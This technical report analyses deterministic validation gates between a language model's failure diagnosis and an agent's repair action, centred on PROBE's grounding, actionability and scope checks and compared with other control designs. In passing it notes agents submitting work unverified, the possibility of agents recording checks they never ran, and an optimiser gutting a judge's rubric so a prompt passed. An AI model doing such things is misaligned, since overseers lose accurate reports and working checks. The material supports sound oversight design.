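# Rule-based validation gates between a model's diagnosis and an agent's action

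## Why a diagnosis should not lead straight to an action

A rule-based validation gate is ordinary software that sits between a language model's explanation of a failure and the resulting repair. It is used with AI agents, which are language models that work in steps. An agent calls a tool, such as a shell command or a cloud provider's control interface, reads the result and chooses its next call. Agents sometimes fail at their tasks, and some are used to repair other systems that fail. In both cases, it is common to ask a language model what went wrong and what to do next. The gate applies fixed rules to the answer, then passes, narrows or rejects it.

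In an invented example, customers of an online shop cannot check out. The agent that looks after the shop's servers sends the alerts to a language model, which returns a diagnosis that the database is overloaded and an instruction to fix it. The agent restarts the database. Real products work much like this. *Run modes*, a page of Microsoft's Azure documentation, describes an operations agent that finds a web service running slowly because of high memory use. Depending on a setting, the agent either proposes a restart and waits for a person's approval, or restarts the service and reports afterwards.

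The restart in the shop could be a mistake for three separate reasons.

The telemetry may contain no evidence that the database is at fault. Telemetry is the record of a run, including the model's outputs, tool calls, logs, error messages, metrics and test results. The shop's telemetry may show only that checkout requests time out, and an expired certificate or a botched configuration change would look the same. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. For five and a half hours in July 2022, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace could not attach files to support cases because of a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic over many servers. A language model that read a summary of the incident blamed a "backend service, API, or database". Tran and colleagues checked 375 root-cause predictions from three models by hand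 and judged 26.4% of them correct. In only 16 of the 375 did a model decline to name a cause. The models are well behind today's best and worked from short summaries with no telemetry, so the 26.4% is a poor guide to how a current agent with access to the logs would do. The more important result is that the models nearly always named a cause, whether or not the input contained one.

The advice may also be too vague to carry out. "Fix the database" doesn't specify an operation, which database to fix, or how the agent could tell that it had finished. The agent has to guess at an operation, such as a restart. In the Google incident, the model proposed finding the root cause and implementing a fix, while the engineers switched off file attachments and rolled back the configuration change. Of the 97 remedies that Tran and colleagues accepted as correct, only 8 matched the real one precisely. Anthropic's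 *How Claude remembers your project*, documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, asks users to write instructions "concrete enough to verify". For example, it recommends naming the test command to run before a commit instead of writing "Test your changes". Instructions that a model writes for an agent also need to be this concrete.

The agent may also have no authority to restart the database, perhaps because another team owns it or five other shops keep their orders in it. Microsoft's *Run modes* treats approval and permission as separate conditions, and the agent needs both to act. One setting determines whether it must ask before acting, and another determines whether it can reach the resource. The model's assessment of urgency should not change either setting. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give to industrial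 plants, sets the rule that authority may shrink during an incident but cannot grow because the model's output calls a broader action necessary.

These faults are independent. A diagnosis can be right and backed by log lines while the advice that comes with it is too vague to follow, or clear but forbidden. Checking only the diagnosis therefore leaves most of the problem unsolved, which is why Misra and colleagues score the diagnosis and the action separately.

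### What the gate receives, and how it can err

A diagnosis is a model's statement of what failed and why, whether or not it is true. Guidance is the instructions derived from a diagnosis, which the agent receives before its next attempt. In the shop, "the database is overloaded" is a diagnosis. Usable guidance might be to look up the number of open connections on the orders database and, if it is at its limit, ask the on-call engineer for a restart, then place a test order and, if that fails, stop and go back to the logs. A gate can also narrow the guidance, for instance to the first step here when the telemetry does not yet justify the rest. In *Debugging the Debuggers*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a gate that converts diagnoses into this kind of guidance, as part of a system called PROBE.

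A gate can err by passing harmful advice (a false pass) or by blocking helpful advice (a false block). Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A gate that blocked everything would never make a false pass, so a low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

False blocks are easy to overlook because a correct diagnosis does not always come with evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark of fault-finding in cloud systems, describes an investigation in which the agent named the right component and the right cause. The cause was a mismatch in the labels that a network service uses to find the programs behind it, but the agent never looked at the labels. A gate that requires recorded evidence would refuse this correct diagnosis. The refusal does little harm if the agent can run the missing check and come back, but it does more if the shop is losing orders in the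 meantime.

Agents can also repair faults they initially misdiagnosed. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in running systems, agents that had diagnosed the fault correctly went on to fix it in 68% to 89% of cases. When the initial diagnosis missed the root cause, the success rate was 25 to 46 percentage points lower, but one agent, Stratus, still repaired 44% of such cases in one setting and 62% in another. In some cases the agent matched a familiar symptom to a remedy that happened to work, and in others it noticed that the fault persisted and formed a new hypothesis. A gate that rejected every wrong diagnosis would prevent some of the lucky repairs, but it might also lead an agent to form a new hypothesis sooner. *SREGym* did not test a gate, so its figures do not show which effect would be larger.

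### Guidance gates and action gates

What a gate can prevent depends on where it stands.

A guidance gate filters what the agent reads, so it changes what the agent is likely to do but not what it can do. If the gate removes "restart the database" from the advice, the agent still has the restart command and the same alerts in its context, and it may decide on its own to restart the database.

An action gate checks a tool call before it runs, and it is the only kind of gate that can stop an action. When the agent issues the restart command, the gate compares the command with its rules, and the command runs only if the gate allows it.

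Anthropic makes the same distinction for users of Claude Code. Its documentation describes standing instructions in a project file as "context, not enforced configuration". According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), the model follows such instructions most of the time, but can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a file so that the agent treats it as an order. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic tells users to write a hook or a permission rule instead. A hook is a small program that Claude Code runs at a set moment. If it runs before each tool call, it can inspect the call and deny it, whatever the model has decided. This is fairly good evidence on the point because Anthropic is describing the limits of its own model's obedience.

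Blocking a bad action does not produce a good one, however. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark in which faults arrive one after another in a running system, describes an example. A service had received a faulty reference to its software version, and the fix was a rollback. The agent, Claude Code, identified the right service but then tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a third that a policy enforcement layer (an action gate, in this report's terms) rejected. It reached the rollback at minute 52, but the benchmark withdrew the fault at minute 54, before the repair could take effect. The gate blocked one unsuitable change but did not bring the agent closer to the rollback, which better guidance might have done.

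An action gate that checks only the command cannot distinguish a sound diagnosis from a made-up one, because the command to restart the orders database is the same in both cases. The gate must also check the evidence for the command. *OperAItor* (2026), a system in which agents operate chemical processes, requires the agent to attach a record of its evidence to each proposed intervention. It treats a model's diagnostic statements as "untrusted hypotheses" that cannot serve as that evidence by themselves. Without this restriction, a model could cite its own earlier guess about the database as proof that the database had failed.

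### Why designers use fixed rules, and what they give up

A gate is deterministic if it always gives the same verdict for the same input and rules. The model may still write a different diagnosis on another run, and the gate may then decide differently. A gate that always runs is not necessarily deterministic. Anthropic notes that every hook in Claude Code fires automatically at its set event, but that some types of hook then use a model to make the decision.

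A gate of that last type contains a large language model (LLM) judge, a second model call that approves or rejects a proposal. Judges are the main alternative to fixed rules, and most arguments for rules are about what judges do badly.

Engineers can test a fixed rule against last month's incidents before they switch it on, and when it blocks a restart, they can identify the line responsible. A model judge's written reasons may not provide an equivalent record. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that a judge can return the same verdict repeatedly while its justification changes, which corrupts the audit trail. The paper recommends using exact search for any question it can answer, such as whether a text mentions a certain project, and keeping judges for matters like tone. The study measured consistency and mostly left accuracy aside, so it does not show that the judges' verdicts were wrong.

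Another risk is that a model-written diagnosis can persuade a judge even when the logs don't support it, because it reads well either way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running automatic prompt-improvement loops in production, where a model judge scored software on a five-point scale. One library contained production passwords in its source code and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and praised its error handling as defensive. Another program leaked memory until it crashed. The judge gave it 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. These are selected cases from one engineer's systems, so they show that such errors can happen, but not how often. Wahi kept the judge but ran mechanical checks first, and a mechanical rejection stood even if the judge approved.

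*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, calls this arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The system treats the model's output as data, never as a command. It records the model's stated confidence but bases acceptance on evidence that a rule can check, such as whether a quotation occurs in the source. The model handles work that involves language and ambiguity, and the rules handle whatever someone will later have to guarantee or explain. The catalogue also reports cases in which a model alone did as well as the combination or better.

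Designers who rely on rules give up the ability to interpret cases they did not foresee. Suppose the shop's gate allows a restart only if the diagnosis cites an error from the database's own log. A stale error from last week satisfies the rule, which results in a false pass. If the database has frozen so completely that it no longer writes a log, the diagnosis fails the rule, which results in a false block when a restart would help most. The rule can confirm that a cited line exists but not that it supports the diagnosis, and *Cloud-OpsBench* lists among its failures agents that retrieved the useful evidence and then misread it.

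Wahi's own systems produced both errors. A rule for extracted contract passages required at least half the words to overlap with a reference passage. It failed answers that skipped boilerplate or used an ellipsis, even though human readers accepted them. The opposite error began when an optimiser replaced a judge's whole scoring rubric with a placeholder, so that the judge's output no longer contained any ratings. A parser filled the gaps with a default score of 3, which happened to be closer to the human average than the original ratings were. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the selection gate promoted the new prompt. The gate was deterministic and worked as its builders had specified. Misra and colleagues write that determinism makes the declared rules run reproducibly, but the engineering judgement inside them is still human work that needs review.

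Vendors of agents raise a broader objection, that scripts are rigid. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* argues that they run the same action regardless of context, whereas the same symptom may call for a restart in one case and more capacity in another. This is a sound objection to a script that chooses the repair, but a weaker one to a gate, which leaves the choice to the model and can only veto it. It still applies to a gate when the veto itself depends on context. For example, a rule that lets an agent restart databases also allows a restart at the busiest hour of the year, unless another rule forbids it. *AgentTrust* (2026) argues that no set of rules can cover some threats from agents' actions and that those need a judge, though it concedes that a judge alone does not beat rules on exact matches in familiar cases. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which studied rule enforcement in a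 simulated society of agents, reaches a similar division. Enforcement worked best at the point of interaction, while harms that depend on how one interprets a permitted action were left to the model's own alignment and to monitoring.

Several kinds of evidence, much of it from 2026, bear on how well such gates work in practice. Published designs describe what a gate is meant to refuse but not how often it succeeds. A formal proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, but it cannot show that the assumptions hold in a running shop or that the rules are the right ones. Controlled experiments can measure how many more tasks agents complete or how many bad acts they avoid, but most switch on a whole system at once, so they cannot isolate the gate's effect. Experiments that compare kinds of check on the same proposals, as *OperAItor* does with its evidence rules, come closer. Tests with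 false or planted evidence examine the case that a citation rule handles worst, a false claim that is well documented. Reports from deployed systems show which failures occur, but they usually lack a comparison group and often come from the people who built the system.

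## One gate step by step: the three checks in PROBE

When an automatic evaluator marks an agent's attempt at a task as unresolved, PROBE turns the record of the run into a short block of advice that the agent reads before its next attempt. Zhao and colleagues built it for agents that repair code, carry out office workflows or fix cloud services. PROBE first condenses the raw telemetry into evidence records. A language model writes a diagnosis from those records, and the Guidance Gate then either turns the diagnosis into guidance or produces none.

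### A service with the wrong port number

The worked example in the PROBE paper comes from *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents that look after cloud systems. It runs a real application, breaks part of it on purpose and lets an agent investigate. The agent can fetch logs, metrics and traces, run shell commands, and submit when it considers the job done. One of the applications is a small social network made of 28 cooperating programs. One of the faults is a wrong port number in the settings of a program called user-service.

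The application runs on Kubernetes, software that runs programs in containers (isolated packages) across a group of machines. The containers sit in pods, which Kubernetes creates and destroys as needed, so other programs cannot rely on a pod's network address. Kubernetes' documentation page *Service* describes a Service as a lasting address that forwards each request to one of the pods currently running the program. The Service's targetPort setting determines which port on the pod receives the request. If user-service listens on port 9090 but targetPort is 9999, requests reach the right pod but no process answers them. The fault is easy to miss because the pods are healthy. In iximiuz Labs' tutorial *Lesson in Kubelings*, which reproduces the fault, Kubernetes lists both pods as available, but a request still fails with "Connection refused".

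In PROBE's example, nginx, the web server that forwards users' requests, could not connect to user-service, so registration failed. The agent submitted before it had finished checking its work, and the evaluator marked the task as unresolved.

### From telemetry to evidence records

PROBE records a run as a series of spans. A span is one event, such as a model response, a tool call, a test result or an exception, with its time, content and status. PROBE then sorts the material into six signal families and searches each with a method suited to it.

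| Signal family | What it holds | How PROBE looks for trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Token use, share of retries, visible progress, how often the agent changes aim or tool | Flags values unusually far from the median |
| Logs | Tool and command output, exceptions, system messages | Groups repeated errors by tool, arguments, error text and return code |
| Traces | The order of events | Groups repeated failed actions |
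| Intent | What the agent was trying to do at each step, such as gathering evidence or preparing to submit | Flags improbable changes from one aim to the next |
| Tool–environment state | Whether tools worked, and the state of the workspace or workflow | Groups failures as it does for logs |
| Outcome (optional) | The evaluator's verdict and any failed checks | Turns each failed check into a finding |

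Some of this is already interpretation, because PROBE infers an agent's intent from its messages and commands if the agent doesn't label the phases of its work. When no single metric stands out, PROBE runs an outlier detector over all of them and keeps the highest-scoring stretch of the run. Some stretch always scores highest, so even an unremarkable run can yield metric evidence. Zhao and colleagues don't list metric outliers among their examples of what can ground a diagnosis, but they don't exclude them either.

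Findings from different families often concern the same event, so PROBE combines them. It first puts each finding into a standard form with an anchor, a source, a time span, a severity and a reference to the original item. It then groups findings that match in anchor, time or meaning, and merges each group into one evidence record. The record keeps disagreements as conflicts, such as when the agent claimed success but the evaluator reported failure.

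The port case has evidence from three families. The outcome family contains the unresolved verdict, and the logs record nginx's failed connection to user-service. The tool–environment state shows that targetPort differs from the port the container uses. This mismatch is the decisive evidence because a crashed program or a firewall could also have caused the failed connection.

### What the diagnosis contains

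A language model now fills in a fixed form with six fields. It must start with the failure anchor before making claims about causes. In the port case, the anchor is that the registration path cannot reach user-service. The primary cause explains why the task failed, here the wrong targetPort. The behavioral mistake is what the agent did or failed to do after the anchor appeared, here submitting before verification. Contributing factors give context without explaining the main failure. The last two fields are an evidence summary and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

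The form separates the cause from the mistake because the same anchor can require different advice. An agent that never looked at the ports needs to know where to look, while one that corrected the port but submitted before the change took effect only needs to wait and test again.

Zhao and colleagues define confidence as an estimate of how well the evidence supports the diagnosis, and they warn that it is not a calibrated probability of being correct. None of the gate's published rules uses the score, so a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.99 still fails if neither its cause nor its anchor has evidence. Ignoring a high score is sensible, since the model that wrote the diagnosis also wrote the score. But a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.1 passes if it satisfies the other rules, which seems harder to defend. A designer could use low scores to narrow the advice without allowing high scores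 to widen it.

### The rules of the gate

The paper describes the Guidance Gate in prose. Written as an algorithm, it comes to roughly this:

1. Trace the primary cause and the failure anchor to the evidence records. If neither can be traced, refuse the advice and go to step 6.
2. Rule out as a target any file path, service name or other location that the records do not support.
3. Check that the advice specifies a target, an operation, a verification signal and a boundary condition. If it does not, refuse it and go to step 6.
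4. Check the scope. If an infrastructure failure dominates the diagnosis, such as a platform outage, a persistent connection failure, an out-of-memory error or a container crash, give no direct correction. Limit the advice to verifying, collecting evidence or not finishing too early.
5. Build the guidance from the fields that passed.
6. Hand the result to a formatter, which writes the hint for the next attempt. Accepted guidance becomes the main hint. After a refusal, the formatter may add cautious hints that the telemetry supports, such as rerunning a test or re-checking the evidence.

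Step 1 is the grounding check, and step 2 supplements it. Steps 3 and 4 make up what the paper calls the actionability filter.

The target in step 3 is what the agent should revisit, and the operation is what it should do there. The verification signal is the evidence to check afterwards. The boundary condition determines when the agent should stop, avoid repeating itself or go back to collecting evidence. Half of the required fields therefore concern checking and stopping, which suits the failures PROBE has to handle. Two engineers reviewed the study's 257 failed runs, and in the largest group, 83 runs, the agent had gone ahead without properly verifying the result.

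The port case passes every step. The anchor traces to the nginx log and the cause to the recorded port mismatch. The records support user-service as a name, so it can serve as part of the target. A wrong setting is a recoverable configuration fault and therefore within scope. Zhao and colleagues give the resulting guidance as follows:

- Target: the configuration file of the Service, and the registration path that involves user-service.
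- Operation: compare targetPort with the container's actual port, and correct it if they differ.
- Verification signal: send another registration request and check that nginx now gets through.
- Boundary condition: do not call submit() until both the connection and the registration work.

The operation is well designed because the agent compares the ports first. If the diagnosis is wrong, the agent finds that the ports match and changes nothing.

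The boundary condition is weaker because it specifies when the agent should not submit, but not what it should do if the ports match or if registration still fails after the correction. An agent that follows it literally could keep testing until its budget runs out. An instruction to return to the logs after one failed test would fix this, and the paper's definition of a boundary condition allows for one.

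The verification signal is also narrower than the test the agent has to pass. For repair tasks, AIOpsLab (Chen et al.) evaluates the state of the entire system, because a repair can damage services other than the broken one. An agent could restore registration and satisfy every line of the hint, but still fail the task because it damaged another service.

### Making each check fail

Small changes to the port case make each of the checks fail in turn.

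For the grounding check, suppose the model writes that the login page is failing because its certificate has expired, but the run contains no record of the login page or of any certificate. Neither the anchor nor the cause traces to evidence, so the gate rejects the advice at step 1. The formatter can still recommend that the agent repeat the registration request and not submit until that request succeeds.

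At step 3, the actionability check, the gate would reject the advice "correct targetPort, then submit" even if the diagnosis were correct. The advice gives a target and the right operation, but no verification signal and no condition for holding back. With this advice, the agent might make the right change and then submit too early again, before finding out whether the change had worked.

For the scope check, suppose the ports match and the logs show that user-service ran out of memory and its container crashed. The proposed correction is to raise the memory limit, restart the program, repeat the registration request and return to the logs if the request fails. Good evidence supports this correction, and it contains all four fields. The gate still withholds it at step 4, and the agent receives only advice such as checking whether user-service is running and not submitting before registration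 works.

The paper does not settle how the gate turns a diagnosis into actionable guidance. The guidance must include an operation, a verification signal and a boundary condition, but none of the six fields in the diagnosis is any of these. In the port case, the anchor might suggest what to retest, the cause what to change, and the behavioral mistake what not to do too soon. But fixed rules would still have to get from "misconfigured targetPort" to "compare targetPort with the actual container port". They could use a prepared template for each common kind of fault, or copy phrases that the diagnosis model wrote. Templates would keep the model's wording out of the instructions but would cover only the faults that the designers foresaw. Copied phrases would cover more faults, but the rules would then check only that the model had written something for each of the four required parts, so "make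 sure it works" would pass as a verification signal.

### A supported cause or a supported anchor

The grounding check requires evidence for the primary cause or for the failure anchor. It doesn't require both. This gives four combinations.

| Primary cause | Failure anchor | Result of step 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Supported | Pass | The records show the port mismatch and the failed connection |
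| Supported | Unsupported | Pass | The records show the port mismatch, but the diagnosis starts from a login failure that never occurred |
| Unsupported | Supported | Pass | The records show the failed connection, but the diagnosis blames a firewall rule that the agent never looked up |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | Refuse | The diagnosis blames an expired certificate for a login failure, and the records show neither |

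The paper requires at least one supported field but never states that one is sufficient. The table treats one as sufficient, which is the natural reading because the only refusal the paper specifies at this step is for a diagnosis in which neither field is supported.

The check looks even weaker because the diagnosis stage already requires evidence for the failure anchor. If PROBE enforces that requirement, every diagnosis reaches the gate with a supported anchor, and step 1 never rejects one. Step 1 is then useful only for catching unsupported anchors when the earlier enforcement fails.

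A supported anchor is also easy to find. PROBE produces recovery guidance when a run has failed, so wherever an evaluator reports its verdict, the records contain at least one failed check, which counts as an anchor. A model can therefore start from a true but uninformative statement, such as "registration still fails", and attach any cause to it.

An unsupported cause beside a supported anchor thus deserves the most attention. In a variant of the port case, the agent never compares the ports, so the records show only the failed connection and the unresolved verdict. The model names a network policy (Kubernetes' version of a firewall rule) as the cause, although nothing in the run mentions one. The anchor is supported, so the diagnosis passes step 1.

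Zhao and colleagues write that the gate constructs its guidance from "the validated fields", which can be read in two ways. If the gate validates each field separately, it drops the invented policy as a cause, and the agent learns only that it should retest the registration path and find out why the connection fails, which would be a good result. If the gate validates the diagnosis as a whole, the invented cause stays and can shape the operation, and the agent may read that it should remove the policy.

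Step 2 offers partial protection on this second reading. The gate could not name the policy as the target, because the records contain no evidence that the policy exists. But the records do support the name user-service, so "remove the network restrictions on user-service" would have a valid target even though no evidence supports the operation. The verification signal would eventually expose the mistake, since registration would still fail, but by then the agent might have removed a protection that the service needed.

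Replacing "or" with "and" would block the invented network policy, but it would also block a correct diagnosis made with equally little evidence. If the agent never compared the ports, a model that correctly guesses that the targetPort is wrong has no more evidence than one that guesses a network policy. The label-mismatch diagnosis in *Cloud-OpsBench*, where an agent named the right cause without looking at the labels, would fail for the same reason.

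A better rule would allow guidance based on an unsupported cause to recommend a test but not a change. Tests such as "compare targetPort with the container's port" or "list the network policies that apply to user-service" are harmless even if the guess is wrong, and their results become evidence for the next diagnosis. The guidance in PROBE's example begins with such a comparison, but no published rule requires this.

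Even a supported cause may be wrong, because the cited record may not be evidence for it. In an example from the iximiuz Labs tutorial, a refused connection means that the request reached the host but no process was listening, which points to a wrong port or a badly configured program. A timeout means that the packets were lost, which points to a firewall, a routing fault or a network policy. A refusal in nginx's log is therefore evidence against the network policy, but a diagnosis that blames the policy could still cite that log line as its source. Engineers could write a rule for this distinction, but they would need one for every such piece of knowledge, and PROBE's published rules contain none.

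Evidence records preserve conflicts between sources, but the paper gives no rule for how the grounding check should treat a diagnosis that relies on one side of a conflict. The check also covers the cause and the anchor but not the behavioral mistake. In the port case this second omission matters little, because advice not to submit before testing is harmless even if the agent made some other mistake. It would matter more if the model wrongly concluded that the agent had misused a tool and the guidance then steered the agent away from a tool it needed.

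The paper also doesn't specify how the gate matches a claim to a record. Comparing names exactly would be easy to audit, but it would reject "the user service" where the log has "user-service". Matching by similar meaning would accept both spellings, but it might also accept a claim about user-service's database based on a record about user-service. The choice affects both false passes and false blocks, so the same rules could produce a strict or a lenient gate.

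### What counts as out of scope

The scope rule has a reasonable purpose. When a coding agent's test container fails because the platform is down, no code edit will help, and telling the agent to fix the problem would lead it to make pointless changes. Zhao and colleagues keep recoverable configuration, dependency and validation problems in scope, and withhold corrections only when an infrastructure failure dominates the diagnosis.

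The paper does not define "dominates", and its own example shows why a definition matters. A persistent connection failure is on the list of excluded conditions, and the log in the port case shows nginx failing to connect to user-service. A rule that searched the evidence for connection errors would reject the guidance that the paper presents as a model. The gate presumably judges scope by the primary cause, which is a configuration fault here, so its verdict depends on a label that the diagnosis model chose. If that model mistook an outage for a configuration fault, its correction would pass the gate as long as the diagnosis met the other rules. Distinguishing refused connections from timeouts, as the tutorial does, would base the rule partly on the log itself.

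The list also suits some agents better than others. A container crash takes away the environment a coding agent works in, but it may be the fault that an agent in AIOpsLab has to repair. AIOpsLab injects memory stress and pod failures, and Chen and colleagues give agents the means to scale, redeploy and patch services. Such an agent could probably raise a memory limit, so the refusal in the out-of-memory example looks like a false block. A separate list for each kind of agent would fix much of this mismatch.

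PROBE's scope check sorts faults by kind but doesn't check whether the agent is permitted to make a change. If another team owned the settings of user-service, the targetPort advice would still pass all six steps. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, treats an agent's operational authority separately from evidence. It recommends increasing that authority only once evaluation at the same level has demonstrated recovery with acceptable side effects. To check permission, a gate would need a list of what the particular agent may change, and PROBE's diagnosis form and evidence records have no stated place for one.

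### Fixed rules, variable inputs

Zhao and colleagues made the gate deterministic so that engineers could reproduce and audit its decisions. The model's diagnosis can still vary between two passes over the same failed run, so an engineer needs both the saved diagnosis and the telemetry to reconstruct a decision.

Models can also produce some of the evidence. When an auxiliary model is available, PROBE uses it to write short descriptions of errors, which the paper calls semantic error signatures. Suppose the log line is "connection refused" and the auxiliary model summarizes it as "user-service is down". A diagnosis that blames a crashed service would then trace to an evidence record, although only the summary mentions a crash. *OperAItor* guards against this kind of circularity by not accepting a model's diagnostic statements as evidence by themselves. PROBE could adopt a similar rule, because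 each finding keeps a reference to its source and the gate could require the original log line. The PROBE paper calls the signatures "grounded" but doesn't say whether the gate checks them against their sources.

PROBE can work without either model, in which case it keeps the raw error text and a fixed summarizer composes the diagnosis from the findings. This removes most of the variation, but the diagnoses presumably connect the evidence less well. For example, a summarizer could report that a connection failed and that two port numbers differ, but it would need a prepared rule to identify the difference as the cause.

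### Advice the agent can ignore

Like any guidance gate, PROBE's gate affects only what the agent reads. It produces a hint, averaging about 390 tokens in AIOpsLab, which PROBE adds to the prompt for the next attempt. That prompt includes the sentence "Do not call submit()", but the agent can still call submit() at any moment.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately left the agent's tools and decision procedure alone, which makes PROBE easy to attach to an existing agent, as they did in a Microsoft prototype. PROBE is also fail-open, so if it is unavailable, the agent carries on without the advice. This is a fairly safe default for a guidance gate, because the agent loses help but no protection it previously had.

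To enforce the boundary condition, engineers would need an action gate at submit(). AIOpsLab already has a natural place for one, since all of an agent's requests pass through a central component called the orchestrator. The orchestrator could refuse submit() until a registration request had succeeded after the last configuration change. Engineers would first have to turn PROBE's sentence into a condition that software can test, specifying which request counts and what response means success. The operation is much harder to enforce this way, because an action gate can block an early submission but cannot make the agent compare the two port numbers.

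## How other designs define evidence, actionability and scope

PROBE requires a diagnosis to trace to evidence records, but its rules don't specify how the gate matches a claim to a record or who decides what the agent may change. Other designs specify both in more detail and differ most in how much of the checking a model does.

### What counts as evidence

Requiring a quotation is the strictest way to tie a claim to a source. In one pattern from Handschuh and colleagues, a language model reads a document and returns statements, each with a value and a supporting quote. Ordinary software then runs two text searches without using a model. The test `quoteFound` succeeds if the quote occurs word for word in the document, and `valueQuoted` succeeds if the value occurs in the quote. A separate rule determines which statements to accept.

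One design uses the example of a contract under Swiss law between a provider, Beta GmbH, and a customer, Acme AG. The rule accepts a statement if the software found its quote and a contract can establish that kind of fact. The example lists only the customer and the provider as facts a contract can establish, so the rule rejects a statement about Swiss law even when it is correctly quoted.

A wrong statement can easily pass the tests. Suppose the model names Beta GmbH as the customer and quotes "Acme AG (the Customer)". The quote is genuine, so quoteFound succeeds, but valueQuoted fails because the quote doesn't contain "Beta GmbH". The acceptance rule in the printed example uses only quoteFound, so the error gets through. Handschuh and colleagues call a test whose result no rule uses a "Decorative Check". Requiring both tests to succeed would catch this version of the error, but the same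 wrong answer would still pass if the model quoted the whole sentence naming both companies.

Quote matching can also block correct statements. With a small open model of 8 billion parameters, the strict quote-matching rule cut extraction accuracy from 60% to 45%, because the model often had the right value but could not copy the quote exactly.

ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions), the framework behind ADMITBench, uses references to a ledger as evidence instead of quotations. *OperAItor* runs ADMIT as an action gate in a simulated chemical plant, where the plant's software writes the ledger from measurements, alarms, pump states and trends. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so an entry that is changed later no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. A model can cite the ledger, but its own diagnoses do not count as evidence.

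ADMIT also makes the required evidence depend on the command. Opening the reactor's blowdown valve, which releases gas, requires evidence about pressure, so a genuine reading of a tank's level is not enough. This improves on quote matching because it excludes much irrelevant evidence without relying on a model to judge relevance. For PROBE's port fault, such a rule could require a record of a network policy before the agent removes one, which would stop a repair based on an invented policy. However, engineers have to write the requirements for every command.

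Evidence of the right type can still be out of date or forged. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) therefore gives each document a trust score based on features such as its authority, signature and freshness. A small statistical model, not a language model, calculates the score. A document counts only if its type matches the requirement and its score reaches a threshold (0.76 in the paper's tests), so no number of weak documents can replace an approved change ticket.

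Other designs use a language model to judge relevance. In *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), for example, a model chooses which retrieved records apply to a decision, and fixed rules check that those records came from the logged search. An irrelevant record from that search can therefore pass, and the mistake becomes apparent only after the agent has acted.

*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) relies on a model even more. It is designed for groups of agents that investigate incidents and write a joint report. A judge model breaks the report into claims and sorts them into four classes. Grounded claims have support in the evidence, ungrounded claims lack support, and contradicted claims conflict with the evidence. Complementary claims add a view that neither repeats nor conflicts with the grounded claims. For example, a regional network fault and an overloaded processor could both help explain a delay.

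Each claim has a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on its type of support. A match with a tool's output weighs close to 1 and an inference weighs less. If G, U, X and K are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims, the score is

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily contradictions count. At 0.80 or above, the report proceeds. From 0.65 up to 0.80, a model rewrites the summary without gathering more evidence. Below 0.65, the agents investigate again. The arithmetic is deterministic, but the sorting that feeds it is not.

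Oddly, unless ρ equals 1, the formula lowers a report's score less for a claim that the evidence contradicts than for one that merely lacks support. Suppose a report has two grounded claims and one ungrounded claim, all of weight 1. It scores 2/3, or about 0.67, and needs a rewrite. If the evidence contradicts the third claim instead, and ρ is 0.5 as in Kamelhar's tests, the report scores 2/2.5, or 0.80, and proceeds. Kamelhar calls ρ a penalty, but it is one only in comparison with ignoring contradictions altogether.

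Low weights cause a similar problem. An unsupported inference with a weight of 0.5, alongside the same two grounded claims, also gives a score of 0.80. Kamelhar suggests that strict deployments lower the weight of inferences towards zero to force reliance on tool output. But at zero, the unsupported inference drops out of the formula and the score rises to 1.

The results also depend on the judge. Kamelhar tested the design on FEVER, a collection of short claims with evidence from Wikipedia. On the same 50 claims, one judge model caught 31% of the contradicted ones and two others caught 15%. In a run of 200 claims, another judge caught only 6%. Of the claims that FEVER labels as lacking enough evidence, that judge classed 44% as complementary. Treating complementary claims as ungrounded cut the number of claims that proceeded from 100 to 18. Kamelhar takes this drop as evidence that the class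 is valuable, but the additional passes are an improvement only if they are correct, and many of these claims had too little evidence.

### Turning a diagnosis into a command

PROBE's guidance must contain a target, an operation, a verification signal and a boundary condition. ADMIT requires a longer form, called an action record. Misra and colleagues list its minimum contents:

- the action and its parameters
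- the diagnosis
- the cited evidence
- the checks already performed
- the authority under which the system acts
- the model's confidence
- whether the action is reversible, and how to recover if it fails
- the information an auditor needs to trace the decision

This form covers what happens before an action, and what happens if the action goes wrong, better than PROBE's does. It has no separate entry for the result that would show success or for when the agent should stop, so a designer could usefully combine the two forms.

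*OperAItor* sets stricter requirements for higher-stakes actions. To change a controller's target value, the agent must cite relevant process evidence and record checks that the controller is in automatic mode and that its measurement is sound. Opening the blowdown valve also requires a recovery plan. Some actions require a minimum confidence as well, but the other conditions still apply, so high confidence alone cannot admit an action. PROBE's published rules lack this safeguard. Because an agent can record a check it did not perform, a gate should compare such entries with the plant's own data wherever it can.

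A form can be complete and still present a guess as an instruction. *Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in laboratory notebooks that an agent used to decide how to process instrument recordings. It calls turning a doubt into a command "uncertainty laundering". For example, the software might turn the remark "I am not sure the second read is reliable" into an instruction to discard the recording. The opposite error, "directive loss", occurs when the agent treats "this part is invalid, truncate it" as an opinion and keeps the data. For a gate, uncertainty laundering would be a false pass and directive loss would be a false block.

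Their system labels each relevant passage by how firmly the author wrote it:

- FACT is an unhedged statement. It can justify a strong action, such as cutting or discarding a recording, but only if the recording's signal also supports the action.
- JUDGMENT is a tentative assessment. By default, the agent keeps the data and marks it for review.
- SUGGESTION is optional advice, and the agent need not follow it.

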